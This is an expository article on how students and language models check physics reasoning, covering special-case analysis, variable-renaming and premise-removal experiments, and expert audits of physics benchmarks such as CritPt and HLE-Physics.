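The bullet question measured whether students could evaluate a formula when asked. In ordinary coursework, they seldom do so unprompted. In *Surprise! students don't do special-case analysis when unaware of it* (2018), Lenz and Gire interviewed 11 introductory physics students about how they reflect on their answers. None of them tried a special case, although six were taking a course whose homework instructions specifically suggested it. In *Students' lack of awareness surrounding special-case analysis*, Lenz and Gire add that they had designed one of the interview problems to encourage the check. When the interviewers later asked about limiting and special cases by name, nine students could not remember encountering the idea, and two said it sounded familiar.

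More advanced students do a little better. *Upper-division student difficulties with Separation of Variables* (2015) examined students' use of a technique for finding the electric potential around charged objects. Two of the five students interviewed checked their solutions without being prompted, one by checking the units and the other the boundary conditions. Neither considered the potential far away, where any object with a net charge resembles a point charge and the sign of the potential matches the sign of the total charge. The interviewers asked three students about this limit, and all three needed explicit guidance to see the connection, so they could hardly have used it as a check on their own.

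Students seem to learn to check units first. Burkholder, Blackmon and Wieman found that students who had taken one introductory physics course mostly used strategies of intermediate sophistication, such as analysing the units of an expression. In a review of the research, Hofmann and colleagues report that students learn dimensional checks early and reliably, but need sustained practice to learn to check limiting cases, special cases and functional dependence. Explicit teaching increases the use of these checks, though more for some than for others.

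Students may not think they need to consider the situation a problem describes. In an experiment that Hofmann and colleagues retell, researchers told primary school children that a boat carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the two numbers to get an answer. Years of exercises had taught them that solving a word problem means doing something with its numbers.

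*I forgot the formula* (2025) describes exceptions in which students, without prompting, used their physical understanding to rebuild an equation they only partly remembered. These individual cases show that students can do this, but not how often they do. The students were also stuck, which gave them a reason to think about meaning that someone who has just finished a derivation lacks.

### The same problem in letters and in numbers

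Beginners do much better when a problem gives a speed as 90 m/s than when it gives it as v, which suggests that they don't automatically connect letters with their physical meaning. *How numbers help students solve physics problems* (Torigoe, 2011) draws on exams that Torigoe studied with Gary Gladding, in which students averaged 85 to 95% on certain problems with numbers and 45 to 60% on the same problems with letters. Gaps that large are rare, but differences of ten points or more are common. On another problem, 765 students each saw one version, and the averages were 79.6% with numbers and 63.4% with letters.

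To find out why, Torigoe asked 13 students to think aloud. In one problem, a tortoise moving at constant speed v passes a resting hare at a distance L from the finish line, and the hare immediately starts to accelerate. The task is to find the smallest acceleration that lets the hare catch the tortoise by the line. The tortoise reaches the line in a time L/v, so the hare must cover L in the same time. Setting L = ½a(L/v)² gives a = 2v²/L.

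Five of the students answered v²/(2L) instead. They had used the textbook relation between speed, acceleration and distance, with the tortoise's speed in place of the hare's speed at the finish. When Torigoe asked what v stood for, three said the hare's speed and two said the tortoise's. One of those two switched to the hare's in less than a minute. Torigoe suspects that the three who said "hare" had not considered what v meant until asked.

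The usual checks of units and of how the answer depends on v and L can't catch this mistake, because dimensions alone force the answer to be some number times v²/L, and the wrong formula has that form. The error shows up only when someone applies the formula to the race. With an acceleration of v²/(2L), the hare has covered a quarter of the distance when the tortoise crosses the line.

Working with numbers helps because students stop to ask which quantity they are dealing with. In a problem about an airliner, two students confused the time it takes to reach full speed with the time it takes to reach half that speed. They used t for both times and cancelled them. Both students solved the version with numbers, because when they were about to enter a value for the time, they noticed that they needed a different time from the one given. But a student who works in numbers from the start gives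 up most physical checks on the final result, because an answer such as 5 m/s² has no variables left to take to zero.

### How a check goes wrong

*Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* breaks a sanity check into steps, based on interviews with life-science students. One interview problem asked for the area of an ellipse with half-widths a and b. The student picks a variable, say a, and imagines it becoming extremely small. Using only the picture, the student reasons that the ellipse collapses into a line, so its area should vanish. The student then takes the same limit in the formula and compares the two results. If they agree, the student becomes more confident in the formula and either checks another variable or stops when satisfied. If they disagree, either the formula or the student's reasoning from the picture could be wrong.

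Each of these steps can fail, beginning with the choice of case. Every student who worked on the ellipse problem tried a = b, which makes the ellipse a circle. A student whom Eichenlaub and Redish call Alma was pleased to see that the formula π((a + b)/2)² then gives the area of a circle. The correct formula, πab, does too, so Alma could not tell which was right and chose the wrong one. As a shrinks to zero, Alma's formula approaches πb²/4 when it should approach zero, but no student tried this limit unprompted. Most of them used it to find the right answer once the interviewer mentioned "a long, skinny ellipse". A language model doing research under a physicist's supervision also needed someone to tell it which check to do.

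The student also has to know the answer to the chosen case independently, as Hofmann and colleagues warn with their slope of 27°. They note that learners often pick cases that are correct but reveal little, and they cite a 2023 study of limiting cases in an electricity and magnetism course, by White, Sikorski and colleagues, for the view that choosing well is difficult and takes practice. In *Student Application of Special-Case Analysis for Physics Sense-Making*, Hahn, Emigh and colleagues found that some students used no outside knowledge and justified the result of a special case by appealing to their own "correct mathematics". This makes the check circular, because it relies on the mathematics it was supposed to test.

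Even a well-chosen case misleads a student whose physical expectation is wrong. In one of Eichenlaub and Redish's group interviews, four students estimated how long a submersible takes to sink 1,000 metres. One treated it as falling freely and got about 14 seconds. Others objected that it would stop accelerating, but the group eventually decided that the number "kind of makes sense" for such a heavy object. They burst out laughing when the interviewer told them that it would hit the bottom at roughly 300 miles per hour. They knew that nothing sinks that fast, but had no feel for how fast 1,000 metres in 14 seconds is.

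A wrong expectation can also make someone doubt a correct result. Kuo and colleagues describe a homework problem in which a person on a 50-metre cliff throws one rock straight up and another straight down, both at 30 m/s. Students commonly expect the rock thrown down to hit the ground faster. The equations give the same speed for both, because the rock thrown up is moving down at 30 m/s when it passes the cliff top again. In the exercise, students write down their guess, do the calculation, and then work out which was wrong and why.

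Students who notice a conflict between a formula and its physical meaning don't always resolve it. Three of Eichenlaub and Redish's students believed that two springs joined end to end have a combined stiffness of k₁ + k₂. When the interviewer asked what happens if one spring is much stiffer, they saw that nearly all the stretching would come from the softer one, so the pair should be about as stiff as the softer spring alone. But their formula gives roughly the stiffness of the stiffer spring. One of them wrote down T/k₁ + T/k₂ = T/k for a pull of strength T, which is correct and needs only the T cancelled, but the group ignored it and went back to k₁ + k₂.

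Bert, another student in these interviews, worked on the problem of the block, the string and the hanging weight. With M on the table and m hanging, a sign error had led him to mg/(m − M) for the acceleration. He tried different masses, saw that the direction of motion would depend on which block was heavier, and rightly rejected the formula. He then changed it and tested each new version, rejecting (M − m)/(mg) because a heavier block on the table should accelerate less. Eventually he considered the correct answer, mg/(m + M), but rejected that too because he thought it would stay the same if the two masses were swapped. He was right that the real system has no such symmetry, but the formula doesn't have it either, because only m appears in the numerator.

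## Experiments that remove or rename the physical context

Bert could test his formulas because he could picture two blocks and a string. To test whether a language model also relies on physical meaning, researchers can delete a physical law from the prompt, or replace the letter m with random characters, and give the same model the same problem again. If the model was relying on the physics, it should now make more mistakes, including some that a physicist would notice.

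### Derivations with missing premises

*Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions* (Meadows, James and Freitas, 2024) applied this idea to a curated set of derivations from several branches of physics. The researchers gave the model starting equations, or premises, and a goal equation, and it had to write the steps connecting them. In a variation called premise removal, they deleted premises to see whether the model would restore the missing physics or proceed without it.

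For the block on the table and the hanging weight, the premises would be T = m₁a and m₂g − T = m₂a, and the goal would be a = m₂g/(m₁ + m₂). With both premises, the derivation takes two lines. Without the second, the solver has to work out the forces on the hanging weight, because T = m₁a describes only the block on the table.

Meadows, James and Freitas hand-graded derivations by GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, and found that the derivations got worse as more premises were removed.

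GPT-4 is long out of date, and the decline is also hard to interpret, because a physics student would do worse too if they had to supply a missing law as well as do the algebra, which adds chances to go wrong. The kinds of mistake are more informative than their number. Meadows, James and Freitas give three examples in which the algebra looks reasonable but the physics is wrong.

### Three unphysical steps

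One of the examples is a derivation of Gauss's law, which relates an electric field to the charge that produces it. In one form of the law, the total flow of the field out of a closed surface equals the charge inside divided by a constant, ε₀. A theorem of calculus turns the flow through the surface into a sum over the volume inside, which gives

∫(∇·E) dV = ∫(ρ/ε₀) dV.

The law also has a local form, ∇·E = ρ/ε₀, where ∇·E measures how much field originates at each point and ρ is the charge per unit volume there. The model obtained its result by crossing out the integrals to get from one form to the other. For a single volume, this step is not valid in general, but it is valid if ∇·E and ρ are both constant throughout the volume, as they are inside an evenly charged ball.

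Two quantities can have equal totals over a volume without being equal at every point. If one ball has all its charge in the core and another ball of the same size has the same charge spread evenly, the total electric flux out of each is the same, but the charge density at the centre differs. A valid argument for equality at every point uses the fact that the integrals are equal for every volume, so one can shrink the volume around a point until neither quantity varies much inside it.

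A dimensional check would not catch this mistake, because cancelling an integral on both sides removes the same units from each. Checking the final equation would not catch it either, because Gauss's law is correct. Someone would have to test the step itself on a special case, such as the ball with a charged core.

Another example comes from quantum mechanics, where position x and momentum p are operators that satisfy xp − px = iħ, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The model ignored the order of multiplication and treated xp and px as equal.

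The harmonic oscillator, the quantum version of a mass m on a spring with natural frequency ω, is a good example of what this costs. Physicists often solve it with the operator a = √(mω/2ħ)(x + ip/(mω)) and a partner a†, which has a minus sign in place of the plus. Multiplying the two gives

a†a = (mω/2ħ)[x² + p²/(mω)² + (i/(mω))(xp − px)].

The terms in x² and p² add up to the energy divided by ħω. The last term equals −1/2, so the energy is ħω(a†a + 1/2), and its lowest possible value is ħω/2. If x and p commuted, the last term would vanish and the lowest energy would be zero.

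Dropping that term leaves the units of the others unchanged, so a dimensional check would not reveal the error. Nor would the most natural limiting case, in which quantum results should become classical as ħ goes to zero. The formula without the 1/2 passes that test because x and p commute in classical physics. The lowest-energy state is a better test. Without the 1/2, its energy would be zero, so the oscillator would sit exactly at the centre with zero momentum, which the uncertainty principle forbids.

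The same excerpt contains a second error, which a dimensional check does catch. Both lines add x², an area, to p², the square of a momentum, without the factor 1/(mω)². Dividing p by mω would fix this, because momentum in kg·m/s divided by kg/s is a length. Physicists who choose units in which m and ω equal 1 may write x² + p² on purpose, so an automatic checker needs the derivation's choice of units as an input.

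The last example concerns Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it passes from one material into another:

sin θ₁/sin θ₂ = v₁/v₂.

The angles are measured from the perpendicular to the surface, and v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of light in the two materials. The model's derivation had light travelling at 1 m/s, but light travels at about 300 million m/s in air and about 200 million m/s in glass. If light passed from air at an angle of 30° into a material where it travelled at 1 m/s, its new angle would be about a ten-millionth of a degree, compared with about 19° in glass.

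Comparing the speed of light with its known value reveals this error, but a dimensional check misses it because 1 m/s has the dimensions of a speed. Physicists often set the speed of light to 1, but they do so by changing their units so that every other speed becomes a fraction of it. Writing "1 m/s" keeps the metre and the second, so the statement is false. The mistake may still not affect the result, because Snell's law contains only the ratio of the speeds.

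All of these errors are in the middle of a derivation. The prompt supplied the last line, so testing the final formula, as students often do, would not have caught them. A verifier would have to apply physical checks to the intermediate steps, and the check that is easiest to automate would have caught only the bare p². The errors also look more like unused knowledge than missing knowledge, since a model trained on millions of pages about physics can give the speed of light when asked.

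### Working backwards from the goal

Meadows, James and Freitas found that the models tended to work backwards from the goal equation instead of reasoning forwards from the physics. This can succeed in the example of the two blocks. Someone who has only T = m₁a and the goal can multiply the goal out to get m₁a + m₂a = m₂g, then replace m₁a with T to get the missing premise, m₂g − T = m₂a. In a finished derivation, this premise looks the same as a law that the solver remembered.

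The equation is right only because the goal was right. If the prompt had contained the wrong goal a = m₁g/(m₁ + m₂), the same steps would have given m₁g − T = m₂a, in which gravity pulls on the hanging block with a force equal to the weight of the block on the table. A solver thinking about the blocks would object to the goal at this point, while one only trying to reach it would carry on. Wrong goals would therefore be a sharper test than missing premises. Kuo and colleagues ran a similar test on students, asking them whether a classmate's formula for the bullet and the rod was plausible.

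The experiment is better evidence of how the models of 2024 handled prompts containing only equations than of what they could do with a described situation. Without a description, the models had little physical context to ignore beyond what the letters suggest by convention. The task also rewarded reaching the goal. Students asked to "show that" a formula holds work from both ends too, and few of them would point out that the speed of light is too low.

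How a prompt presents a problem can affect the errors in a model's derivation even when no physics is involved. In *Controlling Equational Reasoning in Large Language Models with Prompt Interventions*, Meadows, Valentino and Freitas generated derivation problems with a symbolic algebra program, changed particular features of the prompts, and studied how each type of change affected the rate of certain mathematical errors.

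### New names for variables in competition problems

Renaming a variable is a cleaner test of whether a model depends on familiar letters than deleting an equation, because in principle it doesn't make the problem harder. Torigoe's students did much worse when a problem gave a speed as v instead of a number. Language models could handle letters early on, at least in easy problems. *Reasoning in Large Language Models Through Symbolic Math Word Problems* (Gaur and Saunshi, 2023) replaced the numbers in arithmetic word problems with letters and found that a version of GPT-3 still solved them with good accuracy.

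Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, used all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam Competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students. They made four copies of each problem with the variables renamed. Constants such as π kept their names, and the equations, answer and correct solution were otherwise the same.

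One problem is to find the proportions that give a buoy the greatest volume for a fixed surface area. The buoy's volume is V = (5/3)πr²h. In the copy with misleading names, V becomes "surfacearea", so a reader who trusted the names would think that multiplying three lengths gives an area. In a fifth version of each problem, Hao and colleagues kept the overall solution plan but changed the mathematical setting and therefore the answer. For the buoy, they changed the number of cones and which part of the surface counts toward the surface area.

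| Version of the problem | What V, r and h become | Average change in accuracy over 18 models (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | volume, radius, altitude | −0.8 |
| Unrelated words | calendar, monument, daybreak | −2.7 |
| Misleading names | surfacearea, perimeterlength, depthvalue | −2.9 |
| Random letters | mnbvcxza, qzxwvtnp, yrklsfhd | −3.2 |
| Changed setting | – | −10.0 |

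The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 78.4% of the original problems, 72.9% with random letters and 63.5% in the changed setting. OpenAI's o3 solved 51.5%, 46.8% and 38.6%.

So renaming had a small effect, and misleading names were no worse than random ones. A model that relied heavily on names should have done worst when the names suggested the wrong quantity. Accuracy fell more in the changed setting partly because those problems were harder. When another model compared the original and changed versions without seeing any results, it rated 487 of the changed versions harder and 27 easier. On the 537 it rated equally hard, accuracy fell by 3.4 points, while renaming the same problems lowered it by at most 2.0 points.

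Hao and colleagues also report that, when the names were random letters, a model failed 35.7% of the problems it had solved in their original form. This figure sounds much worse, but the model also failed 30.0% of them when the names were descriptive. Its overall accuracy barely changed in that case because it solved nearly as many problems that it had missed before. Much of this turnover probably comes from chance differences between attempts. Giving each model the original problems twice would show how much.

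To rescue the failed attempts, the researchers then gave four models the beginning of an expert's solution, cut off at its first equation. The models recovered significantly more often than with no help, though more than half of the failures remained. Giving a model the beginning of its own earlier, correct solution, translated into the new names, made no clear difference. If the models had merely lost track of which name meant what, their own openings might have helped as much as the expert's. The expert's opening apparently helped because it contained a better idea of how to start.

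Renaming may still lower accuracy in newer models. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Hao and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a sample of 100 problems. On the 85 with valid answers to both versions, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 47.1% with random letters as names (p = 0.021). With the other kinds of name, it fell by 3.5 to 8 points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. However, they also cite *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), which made 13 kinds of change to the text of problems from another competition and found leading models largely unaffected.

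Few Putnam problems are about physical quantities, which limits what we can learn from them about physical meaning. They also define everything the solver needs. If a problem states that V = (5/3)πr²h and asks for the maximum, knowing that V is a volume adds no information. Physical meaning should matter more when the problem doesn't give the equation.

### Physical names for unknown equations

*Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out a hidden equation by experimenting. The model chooses values for the input variables, receives the output, and repeats this until it proposes a formula. For most of the study, the variables had names like A, B and C. A smaller test used 26 formulas from science and varied the information given to the model about the variables. Their names were either abstract letters or the usual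 abbreviations, such as m for mass, and the prompt either explained what each variable stood for or did not.

The seven models were old by 2026, as the newest dates from late 2024. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about three of them. The other four found the following numbers of equations.

| Model | Abstract letters | Usual abbreviations | Abstract letters, with full names given | Usual abbreviations, with full names given |
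|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 26 | 22 | 21 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14 | 20 | 19 | 24 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

There are only 26 equations, so a difference of one or two means little, but the gains for the first three models are large and consistent. Compared with unexplained abstract letters, GPT-4o found seven more equations with the customary letters and six more when the prompt explained the abstract ones, so the benefit does not come only from the formula looking familiar.

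The contrast with the Putnam problems makes sense because their statements already contained the equations, so the names added almost no information. In this task, a solver who knows what the variables represent can rule out most candidate formulas before running any experiments.

### Meaning or memory

One of the 26 equations is c = m/(MV), which gives the concentration c of a solution from the mass m of the dissolved substance, its molar mass M (the mass of one mole) and the volume V. Someone who has never seen the formula could work it out from the units. Concentration is in moles per litre, and the only way to get this from grams, grams per mole and litres, multiplying or dividing by each once, is to divide m by M and by V. Someone who took chemistry at school could also remember the formula. Both people would write the same formula and do better with meaningful names than with A, B and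 C.

In another example, Knežević and colleagues' paper mistakenly gives the formula for gravitational force as F_g = m·g·h. The force on a body of mass m is m·g, and m·g·h is the energy the body gains when lifted by a height h. A model told that the output was a force would reject the benchmark's "correct" formula if it reasoned from the units, whereas a model that used only the numbers would find it.

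Any drop in accuracy after renaming therefore has two possible explanations. Either the model was using what the symbols mean, or the familiar symbols were helping it recall a formula. The Putnam results help a little in choosing between them. Descriptive names change the text as thoroughly as random letters do, so they should disrupt recall of a memorized problem about equally. Yet they lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 3.2 for random letters. Long random strings may also be harder to copy correctly, but unrelated English words lowered accuracy nearly as much as random letters did. This suggests that sensible names help in some way other than matching a remembered text, though a difference of about two points on mathematics problems is weak evidence about physics.

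A better test would use problems in which memory leads to the wrong answer. Suppose gravity pulled on a body with a force βm², in proportion to the square of its mass. The two blocks would then accelerate at

a = βm₂²/(m₁ + m₂).

A solver who recalls the textbook result will write m₂g/(m₁ + m₂). But a correct new formula would not prove that a solver used physical meaning, because anyone with the correct starting equations can derive it by algebra.

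The experiment would need four versions of the problem, two with the normal law of gravity and two with the altered law. For each law, one version would describe the blocks and the string, and the other would give only equations with arbitrary letters. Every version should leave out a premise that the description makes obvious, such as that the string pulls equally on both blocks, because otherwise the description would add nothing useful. If the models are relying on memorized formulas, the description should help with normal gravity and be useless or harmful with altered gravity. If they are using the physical situation, it should help with both. In that case, it should also specifically reduce the number of formulas that no such blocks could obey, such as one in which the block on the table starts moving with nothing hanging from the string.

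The hidden equations of Knežević and colleagues could serve the same purpose if the researchers kept the names "mass", "molar mass" and "volume" but computed the outputs from a different formula. A model that still reported m/(MV) would be relying on memory despite contrary data. None of the renaming experiments described here included such a condition.

### Hints about which principle to use

Writing new problems is another way to make memory less useful. For *PhySense*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had physicists write 380 problems that an expert can solve quickly with a general principle. Some depend on a symmetry or a conservation law. Others call for dimensional analysis, for example by using the fact that the argument of a sine or logarithm must be a pure number. For limiting cases, the physicists added small, irrelevant disturbances to see whether the model would recognize that it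 could neglect them.

In one of the problems, equal resistors connect 25 junctions in a five-by-five grid. One corner is at 0 volts, the opposite corner is at V, and a third corner is at V/2. The question is which of five statements about other junctions are true. Solving this directly requires 22 equations for the 22 unknown voltages.

A physicist can instead imagine reflecting the grid in the diagonal through the V/2 corner. This swaps the corner at 0 with the corner at V. Replacing every voltage v with V − v then swaps them back, so the two operations together leave the circuit as it was. A junction on the diagonal stays in place under the reflection, so its voltage must satisfy v = V − v, which makes it V/2. The three correct statements of the five follow from this.

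Symmetry alone is not quite enough to deduce the answer, although Xu and colleagues write that it is. The remaining statements give V/4 and 3V/4 for two junctions that are mirror images of each other. Symmetry requires only that those voltages add up to V, which they do. The real values are about 0.33V and 0.67V. Ruling out the false statements takes another argument. For instance, the current has only two resistors to flow through at the corner and spreads out over more of them farther in, so the voltage must change fastest near the corner. A check based on one principle can therefore fail to rule out wrong answers, even in a problem that experts designed around that principle.

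Xu and colleagues tested seven models from early 2025, including OpenAI's o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They used three kinds of prompt: the problem alone, the problem with a hint about which principle applies, and the problem with an instruction to avoid complex computation. The hint helps to show whether a model lacks the relevant knowledge or has it but doesn't use it. Models trained to reason at length were more accurate on average than the others, but the researchers considered none of them satisfactory. They report that the models consistently failed to follow expert-like reasoning across the different kinds of prompt, which would mean that the hint was not enough to make them work as physicists do.

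The length of the answers is part of the evidence for this failure. The reasoning models wrote around 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, while Xu and colleagues estimate that a physicist needs about 100. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the models' count includes their intermediate reasoning and a physicist's written solution leaves out most of the thinking. A long calculation can also be correct. A model that solves all 22 equations for the grid does unnecessary work, but it will get the right voltages if it makes no mistakes.

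The symmetry is as useful for catching mistakes after the calculation as before it. Four of the 22 voltages must equal V/2, and the other 18 must form pairs that add up to V. Xu and colleagues describe this kind of verification as part of how physicists work, but they scored the models only on final answers and token counts. A model that checked its voltages this way would have received no credit for the check and would have looked slightly less efficient.

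## Expert audits of physics benchmarks

Like most makers of physics benchmarks, Xu and colleagues judged a model by comparing its final answer with a reference solution, the answer counted as correct. The two may differ because the model got the physics wrong, but also because the reference solution is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the grading program failed to recognize a correct answer in another form.

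Scores on the CritPt benchmark show how much an expert audit can matter. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark as a test of research-level physics, with 71 unpublished challenges. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes them as modelled on entry-level research projects. Experts spent more than 40 hours on average reviewing each one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026, leads the public leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, with only 35.7%. However, when physicists went through the challenges themselves, they found that an older model had solved most of them.

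### The Yale audit

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reports an audit in which physicists, nearly all of them at Yale, checked six benchmarks. UGPhysics (undergraduate physics), PHYBench (up to Physics Olympiad level) and PRISM-Physics (advanced problems) draw on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote new questions for CritPt, CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and HLE-Physics, the physics part of a broad test called Humanity's Last Exam. The audit covered only text questions with a definite final answer.

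On four of the benchmarks, the reviewers looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, had apparently failed. The model had up to five attempts at each question in HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one attempt at each question in the other two benchmarks. This produced 250 rejected answers. Marks for individual questions were not available for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, so the reviewers examined every question within their expertise, which came to 56 CritPt challenges and all 50 CMT-Benchmark questions. CritPt's reference solutions are not public, so the reviewers solved its challenges themselves.

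Each case received one label. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question with a correct reference solution. A grader error is a correct answer that the grading program rejected. A benchmark error is a defect in the question or the reference solution, such as a missing assumption that a solver couldn't infer.

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6-Sol's score before and after |
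|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 | | |

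The model was at fault in 19 of the 308 cases, or 6%. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, it was at fault in 4 of 152.

One grader error involves finding the tension in a rope around three equal balls that touch each other on a smooth table, with a fourth ball resting on top. Each ball weighs P. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference solution is √6P/18. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by √6 gives the second. PHYBench's grader, which scores how closely two expressions match in form, gave the model zero.

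Simple checks would have exposed some of the wrong reference solutions. In one PHYBench problem, two spacecraft travel at the same speed relative to a moving medium, and an outside observer measures their speeds as v₁ and v₂. The task is to find the medium's lowest possible speed. The reference solution simplifies to zero for any v₁ and v₂. But if the medium were at rest, the observer would measure the same speed for both craft, so the answer can't be zero when v₁ and v₂ differ. An HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the θs are angles between stars. No cosine is greater than 1, so the ratio can't be negative, yet the reference solution was −√2. The model's answer, 2 − √2, is correct.

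A physical check can't resolve every flaw. One CritPt challenge is to find the lowest energy of a model magnet, but the problem doesn't specify whether the spins are the standard Pauli matrices or half of them. Each term in the energy is a product of two spins, so the two conventions' energies differ by a factor of four. Both conventions are common, and knowing how magnets behave doesn't help determine which one to use.

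### How far to trust the corrected scores

The corrected and original scores are based on different sets of questions, which accounts for practically the whole rise on HLE-Physics. Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% on 202 questions, or about 96 correct answers. The reviewers then removed 86 questions, all of which the model had failed five times in a separate run. If it had kept its 96 correct answers, it would have scored 82% on the remaining 116 questions, slightly more than the 78.7% it actually scored.

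The new score is therefore only as reliable as the judgement that those 86 questions were defective rather than hard. The reviewers were doctoral students who could see a preliminary review written by an AI. Two of them reviewed each of 84 HLE-Physics questions and disagreed on 24. In 13 of these disagreements, one blamed the benchmark and the other the model. A third review settled each case. If the model had been at fault in all 13, and those questions had stayed in the set, its score would have been about 71%, still far above 47%.

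The reviewers dropped only two of the 56 CritPt challenges they examined. When they graded GPT-5.6-Sol against their own solutions, before repairing any wording, it scored 82.6%. Even if it had failed all 14 challenges they didn't examine, it would still have scored 66% overall, twice its leaderboard score.

The dispute over CritPt is mostly about reference solutions and grading. Ansari and colleagues could not tell which was at fault because they could not see the official solutions. Each challenge had a single reviewer, who was allowed to use AI tools and so could have missed a mistake that the tool and the model shared. However, Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements and reported that its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version.

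The corrected set is still difficult for some models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.6% on it without tools, and Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, scored 28.2%.

The 6% figure is a share of apparent errors, so it doesn't measure how often models get well-posed problems wrong. The corrected scores are a better measure. GPT-5.6-Sol failed between 5% and 13% of its attempts on five of the benchmarks and 21% on HLE-Physics. Some of these failures may still be grading mistakes. On PRISM-Physics, either the original grader or the reviewers had accepted the model's answers to all 74 retained questions, but in the later run the model failed all four attempts at three of them.

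If a question was defective, the reviewers recorded a benchmark error even when the model's answer was also wrong, so the audit is lenient towards the model in this respect.

### The questions models still miss

After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts at each of 45 questions, 19 of which were from HLE-Physics. Ansari and colleagues describe three common patterns in these failures.

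In some cases, the model does the physics correctly but answers a different question. One problem asks for the sum of three diagrams' symmetry factors, which are whole numbers that correct for overcounting. In all four attempts, the model found the right factors (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals, getting about 0.09 instead of the whole number 192.

In others, the model overlooks a case that the question allows. A CMT-Benchmark question asks about electrons that hop between sites at a rate set by a parameter t. All four attempts accepted the claim that the system is superconducting. But the question allows t = 0, and electrons that can't hop can't carry a current, even if they form pairs. Checking t = 0 is like setting m₂ = 0 in the problem of the block and the hanging weight, and it requires little knowledge of superconductors.

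The remaining pattern is applying a correct result where its conditions do not hold. When a projectile explodes in flight, the centre of mass of the fragments continues along the original path. In one problem, all four attempts applied this rule to the places where the fragments land. But the fragments can land at different times, so their landing places don't describe the system at any single moment. The model could evidently recall the rule but did not check whether it applied.

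### Unpublished research calculations

An audit of old benchmarks cannot rule out that a model has seen the questions before. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reduced this risk by asking specialists for 50 research problems whose answers were not public. Many contributors changed part of a calculation from one of their recent papers so that the old answer no longer helped. They could typically solve such a problem in a day or less, but specialists in neighbouring fields would need much longer.

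In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of less than three dollars each. It could search the web and run its own programs, and without web search it solved 46. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Each model had only one run, so a difference of three problems may be chance. Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers looked wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions.

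With web access, GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, which shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. No other model solved it either. Chandra and colleagues admit that the person who drew the curve had information that the solver lacks, and that the intended solution involves some play on the terms of the question. This failure is therefore weak evidence of bad physics.

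Chandra and colleagues conclude from the small effect of web search that the models have memorized large parts of the research literature. Some problems use notation that a person could not interpret without looking up an earlier paper. A high score could therefore reflect good recall of formulas and careful algebra. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) raises the same objection to grading physics by final answers. Zhang instead has models reason in worlds with different laws, such as one in which force equals mass times velocity, where recalling the usual formula would give the wrong answer.

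Models' errors on TheoPhysEval show that recalling a published result is not enough when the problem differs from it. One problem adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Claude Opus 5.5 made a subtler mistake of the same kind in a problem about particles in a swirling fluid. It used the particles' starting conditions from a related paper instead of those stated in the prompt. It did not make this mistake without web access.

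### Familiar results in place of the right ones

In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how common such substitutions are. Their benchmark, QFT-Bench, has 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework behind modern particle physics. The team tested 39 models on it in October 2026. Twelve scored above 95%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol solved every problem.

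Liu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into four types. One is the conceptual error, in which the model uses the wrong physics. For example, GPT-5.6-Luna had to count the internal photon lines in a Feynman diagram, a picture of particles interacting. Each vertex has one photon line attached, and an internal line connects two vertices, but the model counted only one vertex per internal line. The mistake shows when two electrons exchange a single photon. That diagram has two vertices and one internal photon line, but the model's rule gives two internal lines.

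In a calculation error, the model uses the right method but loses a sign or a factor. For example, GPT-5.6-Terra calculated the square of a Higgs particle's mass as twice the correct value, which no dimensional check would detect. An instruction-following error is a failure to deliver what the question requires, including a failure to put a correct answer in a box.

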